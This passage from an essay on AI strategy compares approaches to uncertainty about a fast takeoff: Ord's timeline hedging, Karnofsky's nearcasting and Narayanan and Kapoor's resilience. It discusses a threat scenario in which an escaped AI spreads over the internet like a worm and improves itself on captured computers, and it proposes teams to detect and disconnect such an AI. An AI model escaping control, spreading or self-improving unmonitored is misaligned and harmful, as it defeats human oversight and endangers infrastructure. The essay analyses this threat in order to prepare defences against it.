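Assuming foom can also be convenient in less obvious ways. It reduces the problem to one AI and one project, with no long political struggle and no competing companies. It makes the work of a few specialists seem decisive, since nobody else would have time to help. People then tend to add assumptions that each need their own probability, such as that a small team will find a safe design and that the leading team will use it.

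*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, recommends a different attitude, that of someone losing a game of the card game Magic who knows that most draws lead to defeat but keeps looking for the few that could still win. The reply says this should not mean believing unlikely things because they are comforting, but admits that there is a risk of doing so. The comparison works for a researcher who chooses to work on fast takeoff while remembering that it may well not happen, but less well for a government, which also has to live with the results of its policy in every other scenario.

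Yudkowsky expected that if the world was saved, it would be through a piece of luck that nobody had planned for in detail. The people able to take advantage of it would be those who had kept an accurate picture of their situation and had resources ready. Even someone who thinks a fast takeoff is likely therefore has a reason to keep skilled people and flexible tools available.

### Dividing the work

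In July 2026, Ord thought that recursive self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but that an explosion was credible enough to prepare for now. His middle estimate for AI powerful enough to transform the world was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred years away. He recommended that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise in whatever suits them.

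Under this approach, slow projects can still be worth doing. Ord accepts that the risk of AI arriving first could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. But a project that would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one is still worth five times as much after losing half its value. People avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work pointless, but that feeling is weak evidence of whether the choice was a good one.

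Forethought's research note adds that the best date to plan for depends on a person's skills and resources. It compares how much good someone could do if AI research became fully automated by 2027 or by 2035, leaving aside how likely each date is. It roughly estimates that, if AI didn't take over, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in that case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 case. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once might manage the larger reduction. People with money to give probably couldn't, because new organisations and staff take years to build up.

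In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord judges that professionals in the field are already hedging strongly against AI arriving early, though he thinks governments still do too little. Since then, METR's findings at Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts have made an early arrival more plausible. Someone following Ord's approach would respond by moving some people to urgent work and keeping the rest where they are, whereas a strategy built on a single date would need rewriting every time the forecasts changed.

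Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a different way to make the problem manageable, which he calls nearcasting. It means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. He imagined a company called Magma that could build such an AI within about a year and could delay it by 6 to 24 months for safety. Planners can then discuss particular decisions with existing tools. If they repeat the exercise every few years, they can also see which conclusions change.

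Karnofsky recognised that this set-up implies a fast takeoff, because a world much like today's would have to become radically different very quickly. He thought the real change would probably be slower, but chose the scenario because it is easier to picture and because people would have the least time to think if AI did arrive soon. Forethought suspects that sudden takeoffs get too much attention because they are easier to picture. Karnofsky and Forethought can both be right, since a nearcast can help planners discover that nobody has the authority to switch off a server, even though it is a poor way to decide how much of a national budget to spend on fast takeoff. The nearcast has also become more realistic since Karnofsky proposed it in 2022, because the world would have had little time to change before a takeoff in 2027.

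Some work is useful however fast takeoff is. In a 2021 discussion, *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Steven Byrnes wrote that research on giving AI the right goals was a top priority whether takeoff was fast and led by one project or slow and shared among many. He disclosed that he was doing such research himself, but his view is still plausible because an AI that doesn't want to escape is safer in either case.

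### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would start with society's ability to withstand shocks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, rather than to a separate species or a superintelligent being. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for many kinds of defence and consider resilience the most neglected. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so making each model safe, or keeping it out of the wrong hands, would not be enough.

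Resilience would help at several steps of the internet scenario. Well-maintained computers give a worm fewer targets, and good monitoring and practised emergency teams speed up the response. If hospitals can work for a week without the internet, a government can more easily shut down part of the network where an AI is spreading. Those hospitals are also safer in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. These measures don't require knowing whether a takeoff would last days or decades.

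Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of human and organisational change limits how fast AI can transform society. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeoff would transform the economy within weeks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could spread over the internet, because a worm can spread without a regulator approving it or a company choosing to buy it.

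Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers they produced. METR, by contrast, found rapid progress on well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. A sudden improvement would be a useful early warning, particularly because the people reporting it are sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts.

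But resilience only helps people withstand harm and recover, so it would be of little use if an AI became so powerful that nobody could recover. Someone who thinks this has even a 1% chance of happening has good reason to fund additional measures to prevent it, such as stronger protection for model weights.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025), which people on both sides of the debate about AI's future wrote together, supports independent audits, more openness from developers, and better ways for governments to track AI. It opposes letting AI control critical systems by itself and any recursive self-improvement that nobody is monitoring. Both sides wrote in Asterisk Magazine at the time that strong general AI might not arrive this decade. A year later, the AI 2027 side expects it much sooner, but all of these recommendations still make sense.

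Shared measures like these should get most of the money because they are useful in so many cases. The full internet scenario justifies a smaller, permanent team to work out in advance how to detect an escaped AI, who has the authority to disconnect it, and whom to call abroad. The team would need salaries, regular exercises and legal advice, which cost very little compared with what AI companies spend on chips. More expensive or dangerous plans should wait for evidence that an AI can keep improving on captured computers, since that assumption most affects the result of the worked example.
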